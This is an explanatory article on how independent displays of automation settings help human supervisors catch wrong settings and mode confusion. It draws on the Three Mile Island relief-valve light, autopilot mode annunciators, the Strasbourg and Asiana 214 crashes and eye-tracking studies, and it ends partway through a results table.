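# Independent displays of automation settings for human supervisors

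## Settings, modes and what a supervisor can compare

An automatic system acts on settings that people give it. An autopilot climbs or descends to the altitude set on its control panel, an infusion pump delivers a drug at the rate a nurse typed in, and a coding agent edits files or stops to ask permission depending on the mode its user chose. When a setting is wrong, the machine usually carries it out without malfunctioning, so somebody has to notice from a display that the result will be wrong.

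Engineers build checks into most of these systems. They can also add another display of the settings that has its own sensor or is shown to a different person. Air traffic controllers around London, for example, can see on their screens the altitude each pilot has selected. Such a display may catch errors that the built-in checks miss, depending on what each compares.

### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term supervisory control for work in which a person sets goals for automation, watches it and intervenes when necessary. The term is based on an analogy that the engineers Ferrell and Sheridan drew in 1967. The person is like a manager who gives general directives, and the computer is like the staff who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary form.

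Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define supervisory control in a strict sense and a looser one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by measuring the process through its own sensors, acting, measuring again and correcting, while the person only adjusts it occasionally. In the looser sense, the computer need only turn commands into detailed actions, or raw data into summary displays, even without immediate feedback. The supervisor may be unable to tell the two situations apart, because she sees the process and acts on it only through the computer.

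Sheridan and Hennessy divide a supervisor's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from what happened. Their simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the door-open button to override the automatic closing. The operator can see the door, but a pilot can't see what an autopilot will do in two minutes and has to infer it from settings and indications.

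### Modes and mode confusion

A mode is a state of the automation that determines what a given input or setting does. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a "universal" remote control for a television, stereo, cable box and video recorder (VCR). Someone presses the VCR button and starts a film. When the telephone rings, she presses mute, but nothing happens because the mute button works only in TV mode. The mode buttons do not stay down and the remote has no screen, so she has to remember which one she pressed last. This is an example of mode confusion, a mismatch between the mode a person believes is active and the one that is.

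Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, traced the name "mode error" to text editors with separate modes for typing text and giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then made the damage impossible to undo. Norman also listed autopilots and digital watches among the devices prone to this error. In his analysis, the person forms a proper intention and carries it out properly, but is mistaken about the situation. He holds that people detect a slip only when some monitoring process registers a difference between what they intended and what they did. Mode errors are therefore hard for the person making them to notice, because the action matches the intention.

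Degani experienced a more dangerous case in his own car. On a rainy night he set the cruise control to 40 miles an hour in slow traffic. When the rain stopped, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. He forgot that the cruise control was still engaged, and nothing in the car indicated that it was. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot and expected the car to keep slowing. Just below 40 the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it entered an intersection, which happened to be empty. Andre and Degani then modelled the system as a set of states and transitions. The controls look the same whether the driver has only switched the system on or has also stored a speed and is overriding it with the pedal. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have worked out from the controls what would happen when he lifted his foot.

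Many aircraft systems change mode without immediate input from the pilot. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe autopilots that change mode when they reach a programmed altitude or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe configuration. A supervisor of such a system can make a mistake by failing to step in. Sarter and Woods therefore shifted attention from mode error to what they call mode awareness, the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does.

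Sarter and Woods use the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore as an example. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the autopilot was levelling off, within 200 feet of the previous target. In that phase, selecting a lower altitude switched the autopilot to a mode called open descent, which puts the engines at idle. They think he had not realised how close he was to the old target and did not expect the mode to change. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact.

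The meaning of a number also depends on the mode. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit in which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle in the same window. The entries for 2,500 feet a minute and 2.5 degrees look almost alike, but at a ground speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is only about 620 feet a minute, a quarter of 2,500. A display that repeats the number without the mode has the same ambiguity.

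### Four values

In an invented example, an aircraft is descending through 16,500 feet. Air traffic control has cleared it to 13,000 feet, but the pilot has set the autopilot to 11,000 feet.

- The instruction is what the system should do, as ordered by whoever has authority: 13,000 feet. In a hospital the prescription has this role.
- The selected setting is the value a person has entered into the automation: 11,000 feet.
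- The active target is the value the automation is steering towards at this moment. Here it is also 11,000 feet. It would be different if the flight computer held a programmed stop at 15,000 feet on the way down.
- The actual state is what the machine is doing, as measured: 16,500 feet.

People easily confuse the selected setting with the active target. Sarter and Woods report that some pilots entered a new target without activating any mode that would act on it, and were surprised when the aircraft didn't respond. They suggest that the pilots treated the system like a colleague, who would only have needed to be told the new value.

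The distance between the aircraft and its clearance is the sum of three gaps:

actual state − instruction = (actual state − active target) + (active target − selected setting) + (selected setting − instruction)

In the example, 3,500 = 5,500 + 0 − 2,000. The 5,500 feet are harmless because they are only the distance the autopilot still has to descend. The error is the 2,000 feet between the selected altitude and the clearance. When the aircraft passes 13,000 feet, the sum becomes 0 = 2,000 + 0 − 2,000. Someone who compares only altitude and clearance at that moment finds that they agree, even though the aircraft is still descending.

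Each kind of check compares its own pair of values.

| Values compared | In the example | Who or what compares them | What the comparison can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected setting and actual state | 11,000 and 16,500 | An altitude alerter in the cockpit | An aircraft that flies through the selected altitude or drifts away from it | A wrong selection |
| Selected setting and active target | 11,000 and 11,000 | A pilot who reads the mode display along with the selected value | A setting on which no mode is acting, or an unexpected intermediate target | A wrong selection |
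| Instruction and actual state | 13,000 and 16,500 | A controller who watches the aircraft's altitude on radar | A departure from the clearance, once it has begun | A wrong selection, until the aircraft passes 13,000 |
| Instruction and selected setting | 13,000 and 11,000 | The other pilot, or a controller with the selected altitude on screen | A wrong selection, as soon as the new value appears | An autopilot that does not follow its setting |

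Comparing the selection with the clearance can expose a mistake much earlier than waiting for a level bust, an unauthorised departure from the cleared level, usually counted from 300 feet. At 2,000 feet a minute, the aircraft takes 1 minute 45 seconds to reach 13,000 feet and another nine seconds to reach 12,700, where the departure counts as a level bust. The comparison could have exposed the mistake for almost all of that time.

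All these comparisons assume that the instruction and the measurement are correct. If the controller meant to clear the aircraft to 14,000 feet but gave a different altitude, or if the altimeter reads wrongly, every pair can agree while the aircraft is at the wrong altitude.

### Internal monitors

An internal monitor is a check built into the system. It uses the system's own data to compare a measurement with a reference value, and it sounds or lights up when the difference exceeds a threshold. In the invented aircraft, an alerter might use the selected altitude as its reference and sound at a deviation of 300 feet. When the autopilot levels off at the selected 11,000 feet, the difference is zero, so the alerter does not sound even though the aircraft is 2,000 feet below its clearance.

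A monitor of the same kind with a threshold of 50 feet or a more accurate altimeter would not help, because the difference would still be zero. The calculation does not include the clearance. In this aircraft it could not, since the clearance arrived by voice over the radio and no computer on board holds a copy.

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, doubted that asking operators to watch more closely would work. Designers install automation because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job. She argued that people cannot keep up visual attention to a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, so alarms have to do the routine watching. That leaves the problem of who notices when the alarms are not working. Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it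 until it is beyond control. She therefore proposed that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

Bainbridge also considered displays that show the operator the target values. She objected that a computer that can generate the correct values for a display can also do the comparison and sound the alarm itself, and that the operator will not look at the display if the automation hardly ever fails. Both points are directly relevant to independent displays.

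The objection about the computer is much weaker when the correct value exists outside the system, as the clearance does. The objection about attention is harder to answer. Bainbridge remarks that operators do notice odd behaviour in variables they already look at to control the process, which suggests putting the setting where its reader already has other reasons to look. People may still not read it there, though, and researchers have since tracked pilots' eyes to see how often they read the mode display in front of them.

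*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later reply to Bainbridge, argues that the variability of human performance is an indispensable asset rather than mainly a liability, and that few of the usual human factors solutions would work without it. A fair example is someone who glances at a number nobody asked her to check and finds it odd.

### Four ways for a display to be independent

An independent display differs from the operator's own in one or more of four respects, each of which protects against different faults.

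The source is the sensor or record that supplies the value. A second altimeter with its own pressure sensor is independent in source, but a second screen that repeats the first altimeter's reading will show the same wrong altitude as the first if the sensor fails.

The signal path is the wiring and software between the source and the screen. Bainbridge reports a proposal to wire the displays of the main process values directly and use software only for the quantitative detail. If the computer failed, the operator would lose the detail but still see the main values.

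A second person may catch an error that the first misses, because the two have different expectations. A pilot who mishears a clearance to 13,000 feet as 11,000 and sets 11,000 will find the panel correct however often they check it, but a colleague who heard the clearance correctly can see the error at a glance.

The reference value is what a reader compares the displayed value with. A second reader often has a separate reference value, but not always. If both pilots misheard the same radio call, they compare the selected altitude with the same wrong value. The controller compares it with the clearance as she gave it. Her display takes the selected altitude from the aircraft's own equipment, so it has no independent source, but it is useful because a different person checks the setting against a separate reference.

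Designers can also put the reference on the screen, so that the reader does not have to remember it. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends a similar approach. One of its fourteen rules for designers is to show current data together with past values and expectations, and to mark departures from the expected pattern. Showing the clearance beside the selected altitude would fit that rule, but it would add a new source of error because somebody has to enter the clearance correctly.

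### Two checks and a common cause

A human reader also misses things. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) notes that safety analysis has traditionally treated the operator only as a safeguard against hazards. Wang and Pinto want it to model human failures as well, including mode confusion. The kind of failure matters as much as its frequency, as a simple calculation shows.

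Suppose two checks each miss 10% of wrong settings. Out of 1,000 wrong settings, the first check misses 100. If the second check's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 10% of those 100, so 10 wrong settings, or 1%, get past both.

Now suppose that 30% of each check's misses have a common cause, meaning one fault or error that defeats both checks at once, such as the radio call that both pilots misheard. These misses make up 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of all errors, and both checks let every one of them through. The remaining misses, 7% for each check, coincide only by chance. The total is

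0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)² = 0.03 + 0.0049 ≈ 3.5%

or 35 errors in 1,000 where the independent checks let through ten. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real system.

Most of the 3.5% comes from the common cause, so reducing common-cause misses helps more than improving one check. Halving one check's chance misses, from 7% to 3.5%, lowers the total only to about 3.2%. Halving the share of misses with a common cause, from 30% to 15%, lowers it to about 2.2%, even though each check alone still misses 10%.

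A miss rate like 10% is also an average over many kinds of error, and the rate for a particular kind can be very different. An alerter that takes the selected altitude as its reference misses every wrong selection, however well it does on other errors. Adding a duplicate alerter leaves the miss rate for wrong selections at 100%, while adding a person who compares the selection with the clearance and overlooks one wrong selection in ten lowers it to 10%.

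## The valve light at Three Mile Island

A display that works as designed can still mislead if it shows a command and the reader takes it for a measurement. This happened on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, a control-room light made it appear closed, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. The core suffered severe damage, although very little radiation escaped from the site.

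### The relief valve and its light

The station's second reactor, TMI-2, heated water in a closed loop, under such high pressure that the water did not normally boil. A tank called the pressuriser kept the pressure steady. It held water with steam above it, and operators used its water level to judge how much water the whole loop contained. A relief valve at the top of the tank opened when the pressure rose too far and let steam out through a tailpipe into a drain tank. If the relief valve leaked, operators could shut the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

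An electric current moved a small pilot valve, which let the system's own pressure open the main relief valve. When the current stopped, both valves were supposed to close. The designers had connected the light to the current, so it went dark when the control system cut the current to close the valve, whether or not the valve moved. The light showed the active target, but the operators took it for the actual state.

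The plant had installed the light only about a year before the accident, after an earlier incident in which the relief valve stuck open, yet the light could not show when the valve was stuck.

### The morning of 28 March

At 36 seconds past four in the morning, several water pumps stopped. The reactor's loop could no longer shed its heat properly, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened as it should. The reactor shut down within seconds and the pressure fell. The valve should have closed about 13 seconds into the accident, but it stayed open even though its indicator light went out.

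Nuclear fuel goes on producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so it still needs water. Emergency pumps started automatically to supply it. The operators then cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny. They did so because the water level in the pressuriser was rising. They had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, since without its steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure.

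The level was rising because of the leak. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the loop began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The gauge correctly showed the level in that tank, but that level no longer indicated how much water covered the fuel.

By 5:41 the operators had also switched off the four main coolant pumps, which were shaking because steam had mixed with the water. The upper part of the core then boiled dry. Brian Mehler, an incoming shift supervisor, suspected the relief valve, and at 6:22 the crew closed the block valve. The President's Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on around 90% of the fuel rods. Temperatures in roughly the upper third of the core may have exceeded 4,000°F.

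### The indirect evidence

The operators had other ways to find out that the valve was open. The most direct was the temperature of the tailpipe, which steam from an open valve would heat. The plant computer printed an alarm when the pipe grew hot, and operators could also request the reading. William Zewe, the shift supervisor on duty, later recalled a reading of about 230°F, but the recorded temperatures reached 285°F. One of the plant's emergency procedures listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve.

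Zewe thought the pipe was hot because the valve had opened briefly, as it was meant to, and the pipe had not had time to cool. The crew was also used to a hot pipe, because the valves had been leaking slightly and the temperature had been well above 130°F for weeks. A plant procedure required operators to close the block valve at 130°F, but nobody had. If they had closed it, the relief valve could not have drained the loop that morning.

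The utility also had not given operators adequate information about how hot the pipe should get once the valve opened. Steam leaves the pressuriser at about 650°F but cools as it expands into a pipe at much lower pressure, so even a fully open valve produces a reading of less than 300°F. An operator who expected a reading close to the pressuriser's temperature could take 285°F as a sign that the valve was shut.

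The drain tank's pressure, temperature and level were a second clue, because all three rose as steam poured in. Their gauges were on the back of the control panel, where the operators couldn't see them from their normal positions. About 15 minutes into the accident, a safety disc on the tank burst and released the pressure, so anyone who checked the gauges after that would have seen a pressure below its peak. The escaping water also set off a high-water alarm in the reactor building's sump at 4:11.

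The third clue required the operators to combine readings from two gauges. They could read the pressure and temperature of the coolant, but no instrument directly showed that the water was turning to steam. They would have had to look up the boiling point at that pressure while dealing with more than 100 alarms, and the President's Commission found that they had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The alarm printer fell far behind events and at one point jammed, so it could print a tailpipe alarm long after it mattered.

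Later investigators also had to infer the valve's position, even though they had more time than the operators and knew that the valve had stuck. A reconstruction in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists the data available for each part of the plant. For the relief valve, it lists no direct record, only inferences from tailpipe alarms and from pressures and temperatures in the reactor and its building.

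### How much the light explains

The President's Commission gave the valve light a limited part in the accident. It found that the operators relied on the light, believed the valve had closed and "did not heed other indications". This explains why the leak lasted so long. The Commission attributed the operators' decision to cut the emergency water mainly to what they had learned about the pressuriser level, and concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

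If the light had shown the valve's real position, the operators would probably have stopped the leak within minutes. Leaving the pumps running would have kept the core covered despite the leak. Since either change would probably have been enough, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the accident the light caused.

An earlier incident helps to separate the two errors. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, but they had also interfered with the emergency water, apparently because the pressuriser level was rising, as it later did at Three Mile Island. The reactor was at only 9% power and came to no serious harm. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, later defended the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions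 They Were Trained to Take*.

The records on training support him. The manufacturer's simulator could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level together with falling pressure, so no crew had practised the combination. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers urged it to send operators clear instructions about the emergency water, but it sent no new ones. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that the plant would keep losing coolant until operators closed the block valve. The crew's ability is also hard to blame, because Three Mile Island's candidates scored above the national average in the NRC's licensing examinations.

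Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the President's Commission, argued in a separate statement that the plant's instruments had enough range to diagnose the accident. He thought the problems were that the control room displayed only part of that range, in some ways poorly, and that the operators misread some of what they saw. In 1980 the NRC's special inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, listed misleading instruments among several causes outside the operators' control, along with inadequate training, poor procedures and the design of the control room.

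Operators can also miss lights that are correct, as happened with another pair in the same room. Two valves that should have let emergency water through to the steam generators were closed that morning, and their lights showed it. A maintenance tag covered one light, and the operators overlooked the other for about eight minutes. According to one shift supervisor, at least 52 alarms were always lit in that room.

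The best evidence for displaying a valve's actual position is a comparison with Beznau, a Swiss plant where a relief valve also stuck open. A reader commenting on an article by Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, gave the time to diagnosis as about three minutes, credited a mechanical position indicator in the control room, and referred to the Rogovin report. Diagnosis took 20 minutes at Davis-Besse and 142 at Three Mile Island, so the Beznau figure, if correct, would fit the idea that direct indication helps a great deal. But the plants and crews differed in other ways, and a reader's comment is weak evidence for the three-minute figure.

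### Direct indication of position

In July 1979 an NRC task force recommended direct indication of valve position in NUREG-0578. The agency made this item II.D.3 of its post-accident action plan and set out the requirements in NUREG-0737 the following year. The item covered every plant with an operating licence and every applicant for one, according to NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. Utilities could meet the requirement with either a reliable position sensor on the valve or a reliable indication of flow in the discharge pipe.

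The NRC also addressed the misreading that a correct valve light would not have prevented. Under item II.F.2 of the same document, it told utilities to provide an "unambiguous, easy-to-interpret" indication of inadequate core cooling. The instruments had to work both when the coolant was boiling away without circulating and when the pumps were moving a mixture of steam and water. They also had to give advance warning and cover the full range from normal operation to a completely uncovered core. When deciding where to put each display and alarm, utilities had to consider which other alarms would be sounding in an emergency.

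A valve's position is easy to sense when its stem moves visibly. *Position Indication Circuitry*, from a training course for nuclear plant staff, describes four kinds of sensor. Limit switches, which the stem presses at the end of its travel, and reed switches, which respond to a magnet, signal only open or closed. The other two can also show positions in between. A potentiometer changes its electrical resistance as the stem moves, and a linear variable differential transformer (LVDT) changes the voltage between coils as a metal core slides through them.

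Some valves have no external stem, including many operated by the fluid's own pressure. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that engineers have always found it hard to establish the position of such valves with certainty. One solution is to detect the flow with a sensor fixed to the outside of the pipe, which can pick up the vibration caused by steam rushing through an open valve. The Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, published an interim report on the method, *Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position* (1980), within a year of the accident. Sound-based methods have limits. At the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, for example, valve walls more than four inches thick could impede the measurement.

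Even direct indication depends on an assumption about what the sensor measures. A switch on the stem detects the stem's position, so if the part that blocks the flow has broken off, the switch can indicate a closed valve while water runs through. An acoustic sensor would detect that flow, but it might also respond to vibration from a neighbouring valve. Staff guidance from the NRC (1986) cites an engineering code that requires someone to observe each valve with remote indication at least once every two years to verify that the indication is accurate. A reading at the valve itself provides a check that is independent of the display's circuit.

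Some plant owners later questioned whether separate position displays for safety relief valves were worth keeping. In *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004), the BWR Owners' Group reviewed the benefits of these displays at American boiling-water reactors and sought looser rules for them.

### Showing the command and the position together

Replacing the command signal with a position signal would have solved the problem at Three Mile Island, but it would have removed useful information. An operator who sees an open valve also needs to know whether the control system has commanded it to open. Displaying both signals lets the operator distinguish four possible cases.

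| Command | Measured position | Light at Three Mile Island | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Lit | The valve is relieving pressure as ordered |
| Open | Closed | Lit | The valve has failed to open, and pressure may keep rising |
| Closed | Closed | Dark | Normal operation |
| Closed | Open | Dark | The valve has stuck open, and the operator should close the block valve |

The old light could not distinguish the first case from the second, or the third from the fourth. A computer that receives both signals can raise an alarm whenever they disagree for longer than the valve takes to move. This internal monitor can detect a stuck valve because the position signal comes from a separate sensor, but like the altitude alerter, it would miss a wrong command if the valve moved as commanded.

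Computer screens can cause the same confusion. A valve symbol may change colour as soon as an operator clicks on it, or only after a sensor confirms that the valve has moved, and the two designs can look identical until a valve sticks. NRC staff review such screens with the *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700), which cover the physical and functional characteristics of the interface between staff and plant. The third and latest revision, from July 2020, added guidance from an NRC study of degraded displays and digital controls, which drew on plant operating experience and records of digital failures. The table leaves out one possible effect of degradation, which is that a frozen screen may keep showing a position that a sensor measured correctly some minutes ago, even though the valve has since moved.

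## The autopilot mode display in airliners, and how often pilots read it

In an airliner, pilots enter settings on a selector panel below the windscreen, which displays what they have selected. The flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations on each pilot's main flight display, shows what the automation is doing. The strip takes its information from the flight guidance computer, not the buttons, so it avoids the flaw of the valve light at Three Mile Island. But it helps only if pilots read the abbreviations and know what they mean for the next few minutes of flight. In simulators, experienced pilots have often failed to do one or the other.

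### The selector panel and the annunciator

The selector panel has knobs and small windows for speed, heading, vertical speed and altitude, and a row of buttons for choosing modes. Boeing calls it the mode control panel and Airbus calls it the flight control unit. Separate modes govern engine thrust, turns, and climbs or descents, so several are active at once. Boeing researchers counted about 25 modes on a typical airliner, according to *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008).

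An active mode is controlling the aircraft now, while an armed mode will take over when a condition is met, such as the aircraft approaching a selected altitude. *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration to manufacturers, recommends displaying the two kinds in different positions and colours. In a generic layout that NASA uses for research, the active modes are green and the armed ones are white on the line below.

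An invented climb to 10,000 feet shows how the panel and the annunciator come apart.

| Moment | Altitude in the selector window | Active vertical mode | Armed vertical mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing through 8,000 feet | 10,000 | Vertical speed | Altitude capture |
| Levelling off near 10,000 feet | 10,000 | Altitude capture | None |
| Level at 10,000 feet | 10,000 | Altitude hold | None |

The vertical mode changed twice without any action by the pilot, while the number in the altitude window stayed the same. The FAA specifically says that manufacturers should announce altitude capture mode, even though it is brief, because the same pilot action can have a different effect while it is active. The Bangalore pilot selected a lower altitude during altitude capture. If the autopilot leaves this mode before the aircraft levels off, as happened on an MD-88 discussed later, the aircraft can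 climb through the altitude still shown in the window. The annunciator would show that mode change, but it would not reveal a wrong altitude in the window.

### Why the position of a switch is not enough

The American certification standard for large aircraft covers the annunciator in 14 CFR 25.1329(i). The current text, in eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, requires manufacturers to indicate the current mode of operation, including armed modes, transitions and reversions. (A reversion is a change back to another mode, often a more basic one, that the automation may make by itself.) The paragraph also states that selector switch position "is not an acceptable means of indication." Each pilot must be able to see the indications in all expected lighting.

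The regulation gives no reason for the sentence about switches, but the FAA's guidance makes the reason fairly clear. A button's position shows which mode the pilot selected. That mode may fail to engage or arm, and the FAA wants any such failure to be apparent. The system may also enter the mode and then leave it a few minutes later without the button moving. A lamp inside the button isn't enough by itself, since the guidance rules out both the switch's position and its status as the sole means of annunciation.

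The FAA's *Flight director systems* (1977) applied the sentence to flight directors, which show pilots steering cues to follow. Its *Automatic pilot system* (1978) applied the sentence to autopilots that could take guidance from navigation equipment. Both versions required an indication of only the current mode. European rules later required armed modes too, as did the American rule from 2006, when a revision put autopilots, flight directors and automatic thrust in one section.

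The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), which proposed that revision, traces it to a crash at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. The crew of an Airbus A300 and its autopilot worked against each other until the aircraft stalled, and 264 people died. The FAA then set up a team with NASA and European regulators to study how crews worked with their automation. The team heard concerns about mode awareness in every aircraft type it studied. Pilots said they commonly asked "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

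The revision did not apply to every cockpit. Under the policy the FAA set out in the proposal, an owner who only replaces an old analogue autopilot with a digital one may certify it to an earlier version of the rule.

Pilots can fail to read a mode annunciator even when it complies with the rules. The FAA acknowledges that, in service, annunciation alone may not be clear or compelling enough to communicate a mode change, especially when the crew is busy. It suggests showing a box or a flashing symbol for about ten seconds when an armed mode becomes active, and adding a separate alert where missing the change would be dangerous.

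### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in cloud when it descended far too steeply and hit a wooded ridge near Mont Sainte-Odile. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board.

The A320's selector panel used a single window to show either flight path angle or vertical speed, and a separate button switched between the two modes. A descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as −3.3, while a descent at 3,300 feet a minute appeared as −33 because the window left out the last two zeros.

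The approach called for an angle of about 3.3 degrees. The matching rate of descent depends on speed over the ground:

rate of descent = ground speed × tan(angle)

At 140 knots, or about 14,200 feet a minute, a descent angle of 3.3 degrees gives a descent rate of roughly 820 feet a minute. The aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet a minute, four times as fast. Because 3.3 and 3,300 match so neatly, most later accounts treat the confusion as a fact. Rosenkrans, for example, quotes an FAA-funded website on cockpit automation, according to which the accident report attributed the accident to an unintentional command by a crew who believed that another vertical mode was selected.

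In its formal conclusions, the French commission of inquiry did not establish with certainty why the aircraft descended so fast. It thought it fairly probable that the crew had either confused the two modes or selected a wrong value. It considered a fault in the selector panel highly unlikely but did not rule it out.

The possible explanations differ in which display could have exposed the error. If the crew confused the modes, the number in the window was the one they wanted, and they had to read the abbreviation beside it to see that the mode was wrong. If they selected a wrong value in the mode they intended, only the number was wrong. If a fault corrupted the value between the panel and the autopilot, the panel might have looked entirely correct. In all these cases the vertical speed indicator would have shown the true rate of descent, but the commission pointed out that the crew did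 not notice this either.

Airbus later changed the window to show all four digits of vertical speeds. This makes −3300 hard to mistake for −3.3, whether or not that mistake caused this crash.

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came close to recreating the scenario in the mode-confusion explanation. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), 12 airline pilots flew simulated landing approaches by commanding a flight path angle. During one approach, the experimenter secretly triggered the vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft began to sink rapidly below its intended path. Ten pilots did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft had deviated significantly. Rosenkrans reports 11 out of 12 for what appears to be the same experiment, and adds that the annunciator had displayed the mode change normally.

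These pilots had asked for the angle mode, had good reason to expect it, and were watching the approach on two kinds of display. Because they had not made the error themselves, the experiment doesn't measure how often pilots choose the wrong mode, but it suggests that a crew in the wrong mode, whatever the cause, will probably be slow to notice. Twelve pilots and one kind of mode change are too few to estimate how slow.

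### Asiana 214 at San Francisco, 2013

At Strasbourg, a number had two possible meanings. In the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, the number was correct and unambiguous, but the automation had stopped acting on it.

A Boeing 777 was landing at San Francisco in clear weather on 6 July 2013. The pilots had selected an approach speed of 137 knots, and the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically, was on. The aircraft was too high when the pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. The crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot switched the autopilot off and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That combination put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed.

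The annunciator displayed HOLD for more than a minute while the speed fell to just over 100 knots. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact. The aircraft struck a sea wall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

Of the four values, the instruction and the selected setting agreed at 137 knots, but the autothrottle had no active speed target. A third person with the selected speed on a screen would have found nothing wrong with it, so repeating the settings without the modes would not have helped here. The useful indications were the measured airspeed and the word HOLD, and both were in front of the pilots.

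Reading the word HOLD might not have been enough for the pilot flying to understand that the autothrottle would no longer manage the speed. He told investigators that he had expected it to do so. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named his unintended deactivation of automatic speed control and the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed among the causes. It also listed as contributing factors the complexity of the system and the way Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described it. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman use HOLD as their example of an indication that a pilot can notice without understanding what it means.

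### How often pilots look at the annunciator

The most frequently cited figure comes from Boeing. According to Rosenkrans, the company's researchers reported in 2004 that pilots fail to detect 30–40% of the mode changes on the annunciator, even though a green box briefly appears around each new mode. The figure doesn't explain why pilots miss the changes. They might not look while the box is visible, or they might look and not register the change.

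Eye-tracking can partly distinguish these possibilities. Dill and Young, in *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, used recordings from a 2013 NASA experiment. Ten two-pilot airline crews flew more than 230 approaches to Memphis in a simulator with a cockpit like a Boeing 787's. Cameras estimated where each pilot was looking 50 times a second. Dill and Young discarded low-confidence measurements and counted how often each pilot's gaze reached the annunciator.

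At least one of the two pilots was looking at the autopilot mode display for about 12% of an average flight. The pilot flying looked back at it every 9.5 seconds on average, and the pilot monitoring, whose job is to check the flight and the other pilot's actions, did so every 4.1 seconds. The average look lasted less than two seconds.

Dill and Young found that pilots looked at the annunciator slightly less often in the five seconds before and after each change of autopilot mode than over the whole flight. They concluded that pilots were probably not seeing the transitions happen. If the looks were spread evenly, the pilot monitoring would see each ten-second highlight about twice and miss hardly any mode changes. A pilot who looks a few seconds too late sees a mode name with nothing to mark it as new, and has to remember what was there before.

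One plausible reason for the dip is that pilots have to look at the selector panel to find the button before changing a mode. The study can't confirm this, because the panel was not among the nine areas where it counted looks. It also found no significant effect on the safety of the flights. Crews ask for or expect many mode changes, and overlooking the announcement of an expected change usually does no harm, so the Boeing percentage is hard to interpret as a rate of danger.

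Airlines have tried to correct this habit with procedures. In 1998 an American airline association recommended that pilots scan the annunciator deliberately, and not only to confirm their own selections, because many modes change without pilot action. Some airlines require crews to call out each change. One advantage of a callout over a look is that the other pilot can hear it and object. In a study published in 2006, Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker tracked where airline crews looked and what they called out in a Boeing 737 simulator, and found that the crews' checks and callouts often departed from the procedure.

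### Looking without understanding

Sarter and Woods had argued for testing experienced pilots in realistic simulations because some difficulties appear only in complex situations. Their simulator experiment examined what pilots knew about the flight management system, the computer that holds the programmed route, and how well they kept track of what it was doing. They attributed most of the pilots' difficulties to lost mode awareness and gaps in understanding how the modes worked. This left open how many of those difficulties arose because pilots had not looked at the display.

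Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens added eye-tracking in an experiment published in 2007, in which 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a full simulator. They arranged for faults and unsuitable modes to appear during the flight. Mumaw and Billman describe the clearest case. During the cruise, the aircraft was in a mode called VNAV ALT, which holds the aircraft's altitude. To start descending at the programmed point, the pilots needed VNAV PTH, which follows the programmed path.

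Four of the 20 pilots had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at VNAV ALT on the annunciator but did not act on it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why it had stayed level.

| Outcome | Pilots | Share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Had the correct mode before the descent point | 4 | 20% |
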